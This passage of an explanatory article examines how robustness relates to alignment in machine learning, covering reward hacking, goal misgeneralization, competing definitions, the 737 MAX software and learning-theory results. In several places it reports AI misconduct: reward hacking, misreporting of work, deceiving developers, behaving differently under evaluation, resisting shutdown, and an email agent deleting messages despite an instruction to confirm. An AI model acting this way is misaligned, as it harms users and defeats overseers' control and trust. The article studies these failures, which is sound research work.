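# Robustness and alignment in machine learning: how reliable behaviour relates to intended behaviour

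## What alignment and robustness mean, and how machine learning systems fail

In machine learning, *robustness* means continuing to perform well when conditions change or when someone deliberately tries to cause a failure. A spam filter that catches last year's spam but misses this year's lacks robustness. *Alignment* means, roughly, that a system does what its developers intended. If developers hoped a video recommender would leave viewers better off, and it instead keeps them watching for hours, it is misaligned even if it never malfunctions. Many failures are harder to classify than these, and researchers disagree about whether the two properties are really separate.

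Current definitions of alignment and robustness overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, gives "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as the working definition of alignment in much current research. It describes robust systems as ones that "continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances". Under these definitions, a system that consistently does the wrong thing is neither aligned nor robust, though most engineers would call it reliable.

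### Training and deployment

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They start with a set of examples and a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. A formula called the *loss* measures how bad the model's output is on each example, and the training algorithm repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the values to reduce the loss. In reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task, developers instead use a *reward*, a score for how well the attempt went, which training increases.

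Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, write the whole procedure as one expression. Let h be the model, x an example, D the distribution of examples, and ℓ(h, x) the loss. Training aims to find an h that minimizes the average loss over D, E[ℓ(h, x)]. The expression covers each stage in building a language model. In pre-training, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, it measures the gap between the model's answers and those in a set of worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it is the negative of the reward. Some tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, have no automatic score. For these, developers often train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's ratings to score outputs as people would, and use its scores as the training signal.

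The *intended objective* is what the developers want, and much of it is never written down. The loss (or reward) and the distribution together form a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for that objective, and either part can be wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector with a good loss whose training pictures all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may come to rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand.

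*Deployment* is the release of the finished model into ordinary use. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, call the training distribution p₀ and the deployment distribution p*. Developers usually have plenty of labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p*. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. For example, a robot that learned to clean offices may be moved to a factory, or a chatbot's users may pick up new slang. Tests before release may follow a third distribution. Recent language models may also recognise the signs of a test, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and may then behave differently than they would in deployment.

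### What a good average leaves out

An average over D weights each situation by how often it occurs in D. A situation that never occurs in D has no weight, and training doesn't determine how the model behaves there, because many different rules fit the examples equally well but give different outputs elsewhere. The standard guarantees in learning theory cover unseen examples from the same distribution, scored by the same loss, so they don't cover cows on sand.

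Models handle rare situations little better than situations absent from their training data, because rare situations barely affect the average loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare two self-driving models that learn by imitating human drivers, where model A predicts better than model B on wide roads but worse in rare hazards. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the human driver did. In a hazard, the human steered round an obstacle, while model A gave equal probability to steering round it and hitting it, so its loss at that moment is 0.69. If such hazards occupy one moment in 100,000, they add about 0.000007 to model A's average loss. Model A still has a lower average loss than model B if its loss for predicting lane position on the open road is lower by 0.00001 per moment, even though a car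 that chose its course with the probabilities A predicts would hit half the obstacles.

Developers who know how deployment will differ from training can correct for part of this. One method that Amodei and colleagues review weights each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that situations more common in deployment than in training count for more. It assumes that each input has the same right answer in both settings, which developers cannot test. The estimates also become extremely noisy unless the two distributions are close, and if a situation never appears in training, there is no example to reweight.

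Models also often fail without warning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, gives a first-hand example of speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and did badly on noisy ones while reporting high confidence. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are correct. Good calibration doesn't remove errors by itself, but it lets a hospital, for example, send doubtful diagnoses to a doctor. The paper therefore calls for models that, under distribution shift, often perform well and can detect when they are performing badly.

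Classifying behaviour only as right or wrong can also be too coarse. *Regret* is how much worse a system does than the best possible system would in the same situation. If a delivery robot takes 50 minutes over a trip that the best possible robot would finish in 30, its regret is 20 minutes.

### Deliberate attack

The failures described so far happen by accident, but an *adversarial example* is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a model fail. A slide by Mądry in *Robust ML* shows a picture that a classifier labels "airplane" with 91% confidence. Adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to the picture makes the classifier label it "radiator" with 99% confidence.

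*Adversarial training* is the usual countermeasure: developers search for inputs on which the model fails and train it on those. The algorithm minimises the average of the worst loss that any permitted alteration δ can cause, E[max over δ of loss(x + δ)], instead of the average loss. The result depends heavily on which alterations are permitted. A common choice limits how far the pixel values may move, which does not cover a change in the weather or the time of day. Mądry names "lack of proper specification" as the overarching challenge for the field. Robustness research therefore has its own proxy problem, because someone has to specify which disturbances matter, and the list will have gaps.

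### Four ways to lose a contract

Suppose a company trains an assistant to clear an email inbox. The developers want it to keep every message that still needs attention and delete the rest. In each of four versions of this story, the assistant deletes a signed contract from a client.

In one version, the reward counts the messages left in the inbox, and fewer is better. The assistant deletes every message and gets the maximum reward. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the proxy by means that defeat the intended objective. Amodei and colleagues identify a wrong objective by whether the harm would persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More training would only make this assistant delete messages faster. Language models have a less obvious version of the same fault. A model that learned to predict likely text may give untruthful answers when the likely text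 is false, as noted in the abstract of a talk at the Fields Institute's *Aligning ML Systems with Human Intent*.

Even if the developers repaired the reward by having owners check every deletion and mark down each mistake, the assistant could still learn the wrong rule. Suppose that in all the training inboxes the important mail came from colleagues and the mail from outside was advertising. "Keep what matters" and "keep what colleagues send" then earn the same reward, and suppose the assistant learns the rule about colleagues. In use, it finds the client's contract, recognises an outside address and deletes it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this as "a specific form of robustness failure", in which the learned program competently pursues the wrong goal. Researchers who split robustness in two would say that the assistant kept its *capability robustness*,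 its competence in new situations at whatever it is in effect pursuing, but lost its *objective robustness*, its continued pursuit of the training objective in those situations.

An assistant with the right aim can also delete the contract. If the client sends it as a crooked photograph, a kind of file that none of its training inboxes contained, the assistant may mistake it for a leaflet and delete it. This is a failure of capability robustness, because the deletion serves none of the assistant's aims and it would have kept a legible copy.

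A capable assistant can also fail because its information is wrong. Suppose it reads the contract correctly, then looks the client up in the company's records, which list the account as closed and say to delete anything from closed accounts. The records are out of date, so the assistant deletes a contract it should have kept. A careful human clerk might have done the same. The fix is to correct the records, although an assistant that asked the owner whenever two sources disagreed would have caught the error. If a rival had planted the false entry, the same event would be an attack.

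The assistant may then report that it deleted nothing of value. *The Singapore Consensus* would class that report as an honest error if it agrees with the assistant's internal representation of the facts, and as dishonesty if it contradicts what the assistant internally "believes".

All four failures look alike to the owner, because in each case the contract is gone. Telling them apart requires a rerun with one thing changed: the reward, the mix of senders in training, the quality of the photograph, or the entry in the records. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that failures can also occur together, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system also generalises it badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a program that passes every supplied test but contains a subtle bug on an input that nobody tested. The bug looks the same whether the model that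 wrote the program exploited the tests or failed to generalise beyond them.

Which of these cases count as misalignment depends on the definition. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system has *intent alignment* if it "is trying to do what you want it to do". By that definition, the assistant that misread the photograph and the one that trusted the records were aligned. None of the four had *impact alignment*, which means not taking actions that people would judge harmful, whatever the system was trying to do. The word "trying" is awkward to apply to a model because scientists still know little about what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. In practice, much research is limited to behaviour.

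A real case similar to the invented one happened in February 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, had tried out OpenClaw, an AI agent that handles email and other chores, on a small "toy" inbox. Yue then ran it on a full inbox with an instruction to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages, and Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents.

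Ahmed says the real inbox was too large for the safety instructions that had worked in the pilot. This suggests that the agent's skill broke down under a distribution shift, in this case a larger inbox. But the anecdote doesn't rule out other explanations, since an agent whose training rewarded finishing tasks more than checking with people could also have emptied the inbox.

### Rare faults under search

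How much a rare fault matters depends on what chooses the inputs. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time will fail about 1,000 times in a million random uses, which can be acceptable in a product with an undo button.

Someone searching for a failure can try many options and needs only one to go wrong. If they try 1,000 independent options and each passes with probability 0.999, all of them pass with probability 0.999^1000, about 37%, so the search finds at least one fault about 63% of the time. With 3,000 options, the figure is 95%. If the developers cut the fault rate tenfold, to 0.01%, a search through 1,000 options succeeds only about 10% of the time, but a search through 10,000 still succeeds about 63% of the time.

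An automated search can also find a model's faults, without any malicious intent. Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 plans for each inbox and carries out the one that a reward model scores highest, but the reward model wildly overrates a bad plan once in every 1,000 drafts on average. In 63% of inboxes, at least one draft is an overrated bad plan, and the assistant carries one out. Over a million inboxes, this causes about 632,000 bad outcomes. If the assistant chose drafts at random, overrated plans would cause about 1,000, even though the reward model's fault rate would be the same. Training a model on a reward model's scores similarly favours overrated outputs, because it strengthens whatever scored well.

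Real faults are spread unevenly across queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If query i produces the bad behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a given average rate, this chance is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. If one query in a set of 1,000 always fails and the other 999 never do, the average is still 0.1%, but someone who tries them all is certain to find the fault. Dependence between the queries usually lowers the chance, because trying a thousand near-copies of one email is little better than trying one.

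The same arithmetic limits what a test can show. At a fault rate of 0.1%, a test of 1,000 independent cases finds no faults 37% of the time. Jones and colleagues observe that safety evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. Failures can therefore first appear in deployment, even without distribution shift. Some of this risk is predictable. The researchers measured how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to what they learned, whereas determined attackers and training processes do.

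Robustness research offers wider training data, adversarial training, better calibration and ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Of the four failures, these techniques most clearly address the misread photograph. More varied senders in the training data might also have kept the assistant from learning its rule about colleagues. But with a reward that counts remaining messages, the same techniques could produce an assistant that empties every inbox, even one that someone has set up to confuse it. If the reward instead comes from a reward model that bad plans can fool, making that model more robust is one way to repair the reward.

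## Conceptual arguments about whether robustness is part of alignment

Researchers have drawn the line between robustness and alignment in several places, so repairing a reward model can count as either kind of work. Where a company draws the line affects what it means when it calls a model aligned and which failures it expects its alignment team to fix.

### Sorting failures by their source

Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by where in the process of building a system things went wrong, using an office-cleaning robot as their example. First, the designers may specify the wrong objective. A robot rewarded for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path because the reward does not account for vases. Second, the designers may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can only occasionally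 ask people what belongs to them. Third, the objective may be right but the learning process may cause harm, as when a robot experimenting with mopping puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Distribution shift falls into this third category.

None of these groups is called "alignment". The researchers wanted problems that were ready for experiments and thought talk of superintelligent agents could make the discussion needlessly speculative. In their scheme, the inbox assistant that learned to keep only colleagues' mail has a distribution shift problem, because its reward was correct but its training data were too narrow.

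*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) applies a similar distinction to small simulated worlds built for testing agents. Each world has a reward function, which determines the reward the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. The paper classes a failure as a robustness problem if the two functions agree and as a specification problem if they differ.

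In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, writing with DeepMind's safety team, added assurance as a third category. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines the same categories in its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Robustness means that a system keeps operating within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, specification concerns whether its behaviour matches the designer's intentions, and assurance concerns whether human operators can analyse and understand it.

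Ortega and Maini also distinguished what the designers wish for, the blueprint they use (such as a reward), and the objective that best describes the finished system's behaviour. They described a specification problem as a mismatch between the wishes and the behaviour. The colleague rule is a robustness problem by the gridworlds test, since the reward was right, but a specification problem by this definition, since the assistant's behaviour reveals an objective that nobody wished for.

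*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists alignment alongside robustness, monitoring and systemic safety (using machine learning to protect the setting in which people run these systems, for example against hackers). It explains the division by treating risk as the product of how common a hazard is, how exposed people are to it and how much damage it does. If the hazard is a wet floor, a fan that dries it faster is an example of systemic safety, a warning sign that people heed is monitoring, and a young body that can take a fall is robustness. Alignment makes the AI system itself less of a hazard. Halving any one factor halves the risk, so separate teams could each make progress.

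The paper's examples are harder to separate into robustness and alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues want learned reward functions to withstand the models that optimise against them, which makes robustness a component of alignment work. They also place "competent errors" under robustness, such as an assistant that can book flights with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. Under alignment, they discuss systems that pursue an objective other than the one their designers wrote. They cite the same earlier work in both discussions.

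### Defining alignment by what a system is trying to do

Another way to divide the problem is by motive. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI A aligned with its operator H if A is trying to do what H wants, an idea now called intent alignment. Suppose A buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano still counts A as aligned, because A was trying to get what H wanted. This reads "what H wants" *de dicto*, so that A aims at whatever fits that description. On a *de re* reading, A would have to aim at the thing H in fact wants, which is oranges, so A would not be aligned. On Christiano's view, learning more about H makes A a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

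Christiano left honest errors out of his definition of alignment because the extra problems a wider definition would include seemed much less urgent to him and would probably need quite different techniques. His narrow definition still requires an AI to try to do what its operator wants when clarifying the operator's preferences. For example, an aligned AI would decide whether to ask if its operator prefers apples or oranges by weighing how much the decision matters to the operator, how sure the AI already is, and how annoying the question would be. The AI could also misjudge whether to ask.

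Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes nearly the same distinction. It defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the system did not foresee, such as burning out a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. The plan uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include a model with an "instinctive" bias and a model that training has led to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good.

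The plan sets mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect it to work about as well on AI. They also expect better capabilities to reduce mistakes. But in the talk *System Two Safety*, Shane Legg, one of the plan's co-authors, argues that a powerful agent with a slightly flawed model of the world will make mistakes that no competent person would make, and that this alone makes it unsafe. The two positions are compatible if mistakes do become rarer as models improve, which is an empirical question.

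Critics have also challenged the distinction between honest errors and wrong aims. The assistant with the rule about colleagues may be trying to keep colleagues' mail, which would make it misaligned. Or it may be trying to keep whatever its owner values and have wrongly concluded that only colleagues' mail qualifies, which would put it in the same position as the shopper with the apples. In either case, it deletes the client's contract. One way to look for a difference is to tell the assistant that client mail matters and see whether it changes its behaviour in cases the correction didn't mention. But the definition doesn't specify how wrong a system can be about its user's wishes and still count as trying to fulfil them.

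Another criticism is that the narrow definition treats some urgent problems as matters of competence rather than alignment. Human judgement may have something like adversarial examples. A well-meaning AI that searches for ways to please people, or for arguments that persuade them, could find options that appeal to a weakness in their judgement and leave them worse off. On Christiano's definition, this would be an error by an aligned system. The error would be no less important, but a research programme organised around the definition could easily neglect it.

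Definitions of alignment based on consequences avoid the question of motive. Impact alignment depends only on whether people would judge the system's actions harmful, which is what matters most to whoever is affected. But this definition is less useful for organising research, because almost anything can contribute to a bad outcome. If an AI might cause an accident through ignorance of some law of physics, then physics counts as alignment research. Physics could be excluded by calling a system aligned if it would produce good outcomes with unlimited computing power, since it could then work out the physics for itself. However, that definition would put no constraint on what real systems do with limited computing power.

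In the talk *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) aims for intent alignment, which means getting a system to conform to its designer's intended goals. The talk avoids claims about the model's own intent. Steinhardt counts a misleading output as deceptive if it earned the model more reward than it would have got without misleading anyone. Researchers can check this without deciding what the model was trying to do.

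### Robustness with two dimensions

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed separate axes for robustness of capability and robustness of alignment with the training objective. Engineers usually measure robustness as one quantity, the drop in a system's score when conditions change. But two systems with the same drop can behave very differently, because one may break down and achieve little while the other competently achieves something its developers didn't train it for. Mikulik argued that the competent failure is generally more dangerous. For example, a system that stays capable enough in new situations might hinder people who try to shut it down.

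More robustness is therefore not always an improvement. Suppose the assistant with the rule about colleagues receives 1,000 contracts from clients, 400 of them as crooked photographs. It can't read the photographs, so it leaves them in the inbox and deletes the other 600 contracts. Its developers then improve its capability robustness by making it better at handling unfamiliar images. The assistant now recognises all 1,000 contracts as outside mail and deletes them, which leaves its owner worse off.

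The example depends on confusion being harmless. Leaving an email alone is usually safe, but a confused controller in a power station or a car may do great damage by doing nothing or acting randomly. Mikulik therefore claims only that, for some systems, people would prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

### Hubinger's chain of implications

Evan Hubinger, who had worked with Mikulik on these ideas, arranged them into a set of implications. In Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), the *base objective* is the one that training optimises, and the *behavioural objective* is the one that the finished system appears to pursue. An objective is *outer aligned* if every model that performed optimally on it, after perfect training on unlimited data, would have intent alignment. The two main implications are:

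outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

The first implication is that outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment. Outer alignment means that the base objective captures what people want, and objective robustness means that the behavioural objective agrees with the base objective, even in new situations. If both hold, the behavioural objective agrees with what people want. Hubinger defines a system as intent aligned if the best possible policy for its behavioural objective would do nothing that people judge bad, so the definition describes how the system would act if it never made mistakes.

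A system with a good behavioural objective can still act badly by mistake. If it also has capability robustness, meaning that it pursues its objective effectively even in unfamiliar conditions, its actions will be good too.

Neither arrow is a strict implication. Capability robustness only requires a system to perform "well", while intent alignment describes an optimal policy. Suppose an assistant with the right objective handles 999 of 1,000 messages correctly and deletes the other, which is a contract. Most people would say that a score of 99.9% of the maximum is performing well, but the deletion still harms the owner. The implication holds only if "well" rules out any unacceptable action. Outer alignment has a similar gap because it covers only models that perform optimally on the base objective. A nearly optimal model could in principle do something terrible.

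The implications also hold in only one direction. An incompetent system with a bad objective may never harm anyone, so it can have impact alignment without intent alignment, at least until someone makes it more capable.

*Inner alignment* is a narrower idea in the same scheme. Some models may themselves search for actions that score well on an internal objective. Researchers call such a model a *mesa-optimizer*, and it is inner aligned if its internal objective agrees with the base objective. Inner alignment implies objective robustness, but a model that does no internal search can have objective robustness without inner alignment. Hubinger classes an AI that deceives its developers to pursue another goal as an inner alignment failure if it is a mesa-optimizer, and as an objective robustness failure if it is not. Training a model to make as many paperclips as possible is an outer alignment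 failure, because a model that pursued that objective perfectly would still be harmful.

Hubinger gives a second version with the same definitions, in which robustness means performing well on the base objective even in deployment:

objective robustness + capability robustness → robustness

outer alignment + robustness → impact alignment

Both versions have the same components but group them differently. The first groups objective robustness with outer alignment, and the second groups it with capability robustness. In this scheme, all of robustness contributes to impact alignment, but only objective robustness contributes to intent alignment. Much of the disagreement about whether robustness is part of alignment comes from using "alignment" for both impact alignment and intent alignment.

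The four inbox assistants that deleted a client's contract fall into different categories under the different schemes:

| Why the assistant deleted the contract | Amodei and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Christiano | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward counted remaining messages | Wrong objective | Alignment | Misaligned | Outer alignment |
| It learned a rule about colleagues | Learning process | Robustness or alignment | Misaligned, unless it was wrong about the owner's wishes | Objective robustness |
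| It misread a photograph | Learning process | Robustness | Aligned | Capability robustness |
| It trusted outdated records | No clear place | No clear place | Aligned | Capability robustness, if false inputs count |

### An approach centred on generalization

Rohin Shah, the lead author of DeepMind's safety plan, has favoured dividing the problem by where the model must behave well, rather than starting from the system's objectives. The first part, outer alignment, requires only that the objective produce the desired behaviour on the training distribution. The second, robustness, requires the model to behave acceptably on every other input, which is a different standard from scoring well on the base objective.

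One practical reason for the change is that developers can examine how a model behaves in the situations they train it on, but not how an objective would rank every possible policy in every possible world. How the reward would have scored situations outside training also has no effect on the model.

The assistant whose reward counted remaining messages illustrates the difference. Suppose its training inboxes held only advertising. The developers wanted those inboxes emptied, so the reward was outer aligned by Shah's standard, and the later loss of the contract was a robustness failure. By Hubinger's standard the reward was never outer aligned, because a model that maximised it perfectly would empty any inbox. Shah's version makes robustness one of the two halves of alignment, and many faults that would be attributed to the reward under Hubinger's version count as robustness failures under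 Shah's.

This approach also works for a model that has no goals in any useful sense and acts on a mix of habits that worked well in training. It still distinguishes competent from incompetent failures, but treats them as the ends of a spectrum. Someone still has to define acceptable behaviour on "every other input". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's work on alignment as generalization is one attempt to express such requirements mathematically.

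### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

The schemes of Mikulik and Hubinger need a way to find a system's behavioural objective. The proposed method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain the system's actions. A reader of Mikulik's note suggested using it to measure capability robustness. The evaluator would infer a reward from the system's behaviour in new conditions, then count the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well on that reward. A higher count would indicate that the original system is more capable.

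A system's behavioural objective is hard to identify because many rewards explain any given behaviour. One such reward gives 1 point for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. Every system maximises that reward perfectly, including a bottle cap, whose behavioural objective would be to behave like a bottle cap. If this reward counts as a behavioural objective, every system has capability robustness with respect to its own objective, and every failure is a failure of objective robustness.

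To exclude such answers, the method has to allow for mistakes, so it needs an account of how the system makes them. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have shown that this account can't be inferred from behaviour alone. A flawless planner chooses the action a that maximises its reward R(a). A planner whose reward is −R(a), and which always picks the worst action by that reward, chooses the same action. An observer who sees only actions can't tell the two apart, even with unlimited data. In a less extreme case, an observer may be unable to tell a strange preference from a bad habit.

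Readers of Mikulik's note disagreed about what kind of failure a well-known adversarial example represents, in which an image classifier mislabels an altered picture of a panda. One offered it as a pure failure of capability, because the classifier contains no optimiser with a goal of its own. Another asked why it isn't a failure of objective robustness, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately and the classifier evidently does something else. A third blamed the training loss, which the classifier had reduced by using fragile visual patterns that predict the right label in ordinary pictures. Nothing in the loss discouraged this, so on this view the failure is closer to reward hacking.

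Defenders of the distinction point to clearer cases. Some robots plan their movements by searching for a path that scores well on a hand-written reward function. In a hard new setting, the search can get stuck and return a path that scores badly on that same function. This is a failure of capability, because the objective is written in the code and nobody has to infer it.

People also routinely distinguish incompetence from bad intentions in each other, and researchers can run experiments on a model that they can't run on a person. If rewording a request or training the model a little more restores the right behaviour, the model probably already had the skill, which suggests that the failure wasn't one of capability. This evidence reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it, because the extra training could have taught a missing skill, and a model with the wrong goal might follow the new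 wording for some other reason.

A reviewer of Hubinger's post objected that "performs well off-distribution" has no clear meaning without assumptions about which new situations can occur, and cited the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory. For example, suppose an assistant will meet 20 kinds of message that it never saw in training, and the right action for each is either "keep" or "delete". There are 2²⁰ possible answer keys, a little over a million. Averaged over all of them, every fixed rule gets 10 of the 20 right. To do better, the assistant needs some connection between the training messages and the new ones. Alternatively, it can learn as it goes, or recognise that a message is unfamiliar and refuse to act on it.

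The same reviewer also doubted the second implication. An AI researcher might mean well, reason competently, and unwittingly build a dangerous AI. Because the researcher's intentions are good but the outcome is terrible, Hubinger's arrow implies that the researcher lacks capability robustness. The reviewer could not see in what sense that was true. One can answer that any harmful ignorance counts as a lack of capability, but then the implication is true by definition and no longer helps predict which competent, well-meaning systems are safe.

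### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control system is a real-world test of whether something can be aligned and still cause a disaster. On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air hit the Java Sea at 400 miles per hour, killing all 189 people on board (Sterman and Quinn, 2023, *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters*). An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people.

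Both aircraft carried the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that made the MAX handle more like earlier 737s. It responded to the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and this angle appeared too high, MCAS moved the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down.

Official investigations confirm that the readings were false. Indonesia's transport safety committee reported in 2019 that a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had a calibration error of about 21 degrees. In their preliminary report, Ethiopia's investigators recorded a left sensor showing 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. Each aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to Embedded Artistry's *What can software organizations learn from the Boeing 737 MAX saga*, which draws on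 Indonesia's preliminary report, the software pushed the Lion Air plane's nose down although the plane was not stalling, and the pilots brought it back up. This cycle repeated 21 times.

MCAS can be called aligned because its designers wanted it to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high, and it lowered the nose when its data showed a high angle. If a system can have the right aim and still kill 346 people because its information is wrong, then alignment in Christiano's sense is not enough for safety.

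One objection to the MCAS example is that MCAS was not AI, since it followed fixed rules and had learned nothing. Supporters of the example reply that engineers could have built the same function with a neural network. That answers the objection about technology, but not the harder question of whether MCAS could be "trying" to do anything. Christiano notes that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low capabilities, for instance when an assistant can't recognise its operator. MCAS had no representation of a pilot, a passenger or a wish, so calling it aligned or misaligned in the narrow sense may not mean much.

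The verdict also depends on whether the sensors count as part of the system. If they do, the system failed to do what anyone wanted, because it pushed the nose down when the angle was not too high. Hubinger's second implication then holds, since the false reading counts as a failure of capability robustness. The implication fails if the system is only the software, which had the right objective and followed its rule faithfully, yet people died.

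A system can meet its specification without doing what its designers wanted. Boeing's MCAS software did what its specification required, but nobody at Boeing wanted it to fly a plane into the sea because one sensor was broken. Slashdot's *'What the Truth Is'* (2021), a second-hand source, relays a report that the MAX's chief engineer, Michael Teal, told Congress he learned only after the Lion Air crash that MCAS relied on a single sensor. The Indonesian investigators listed that reliance among the crash's contributing factors. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause it or the other alarms that reading would set off.

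MCAS also kept acting against the pilots. When they corrected the nose with the trim switches on their control columns, the software could start again five seconds later. Extending the flaps stopped it, but the prescribed remedy was to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. A different crew had done that on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, and landed safely. According to the Ethiopian preliminary report, the crew in the second crash also cut the power, but then couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. The power later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A system that gave more weight to repeated correction by its operators might have been safer even with the false reading.

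The MCAS case fits poorly with the idea that harm from mistakes is a minor concern, though Shah and colleagues limited that judgement to harm that would significantly damage humanity. It supports them on another point, because the remedies were ordinary safety engineering. In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration required the software to compare both sensors and switch itself off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS may now act only once each time the angle rises too high, and can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column. The sensor comparison makes the system more robust to one known fault. The limits on what MCAS can do also protect against false readings that the comparison misses, such as when two sensors fail in the same way.

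## Mathematical results on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

The developers of a learned system usually don't know in advance which situations it will handle badly, so they can't write specific rules for those situations, as regulators could after investigators found the fault behind the 737 MAX crashes. Developers want a guarantee that good behaviour in the situations they checked will carry over to the rest. Several mathematical results show what such a guarantee requires, and others show that common kinds of evidence can't provide one. Each result's relevance to real models depends mostly on its assumptions.

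### Alignment as a collection of requirements

The standard guarantees in learning theory come from *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning and hold only for a single loss and distribution. If a learner sees enough independent examples, then with high probability its average loss on new examples from the same distribution will be close to the lowest it could have achieved.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend this idea in a framework they call *Aligned-PAC learning*, which replaces the single proxy with a large collection of requirements. A requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ). Here ℓ is a loss, D is a distribution of examples on which to measure it, and τ is a threshold, the highest average loss that is acceptable. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T. The aim is to find a model h that minimises the probability of violating a requirement drawn at random from T:

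P over (ℓ, D, τ) from T of [ E over x from D of ℓ(h, x) > τ ]

Model A, the better imitator in the driving example, had the lower average loss even though it would have hit half the obstacles in rare hazards. In Aligned-PAC, imitation on ordinary roads is one requirement with its own threshold. Another requirement limits collisions on a distribution made up entirely of hazards, with a threshold of, say, 1%. Model A violates this second requirement, and better lane prediction can't compensate, because improving on a requirement that is already met doesn't count. The rarity of hazards on real roads no longer matters, since the developers choose how much of T consists of hazard requirements. They can also add requirements that override the human examples. For instance, they could require the car to stop fully at stop signs, as the law does, even though many people roll through them.

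The *mis-alignment gap* measures how far success on the training requirements overstates success on requirements in general. For each requirement, take the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the threshold (or zero if it doesn't), and square it. Let R(h; T) be the average of these squares over all requirements and R(h; T_train) the average over the training requirements. The gap is

G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_train)

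Suppose hazard requirements make up 10% of T, but the developers trained model A without any of them, and the model meets all the other requirements. Its collision rate of 0.5 exceeds the threshold of 0.01 by 0.49. Squaring this gives about 0.24, and 10% of that makes R(h; T) about 0.024. R(h; T_train) is 0, so the gap is also about 0.024. A small gap doesn't show that a model behaves well, because a model that violates old and new requirements equally badly has a gap of zero.

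Measuring the gap takes a lot of data. With the simplest method that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse, estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 14,023 fresh requirements and 560,920 examples, which is still too coarse to detect model A's gap. Some of that data is needed to limit errors due to chance. A model whose true loss equals the threshold meets the requirement, but a small sample will sometimes put its measured loss over the threshold, and testing more requirements doesn't average this error away. A better method combines many rough checks with a few thorough ones. To halve the error, it needs about four times as many examples instead of eight, and they proved that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

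### A certificate from 4,200 examples

Developers who only want to know whether a model is good enough can use a cheaper test. Suppose they want 95% confidence that the model violates at most 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, where every loss lies between 0 and 1. They fix the model, then draw fresh requirements and fresh examples for each:

- examples per requirement: ln 2 / (2 × 0.1²) = 34.7, rounded up to 35
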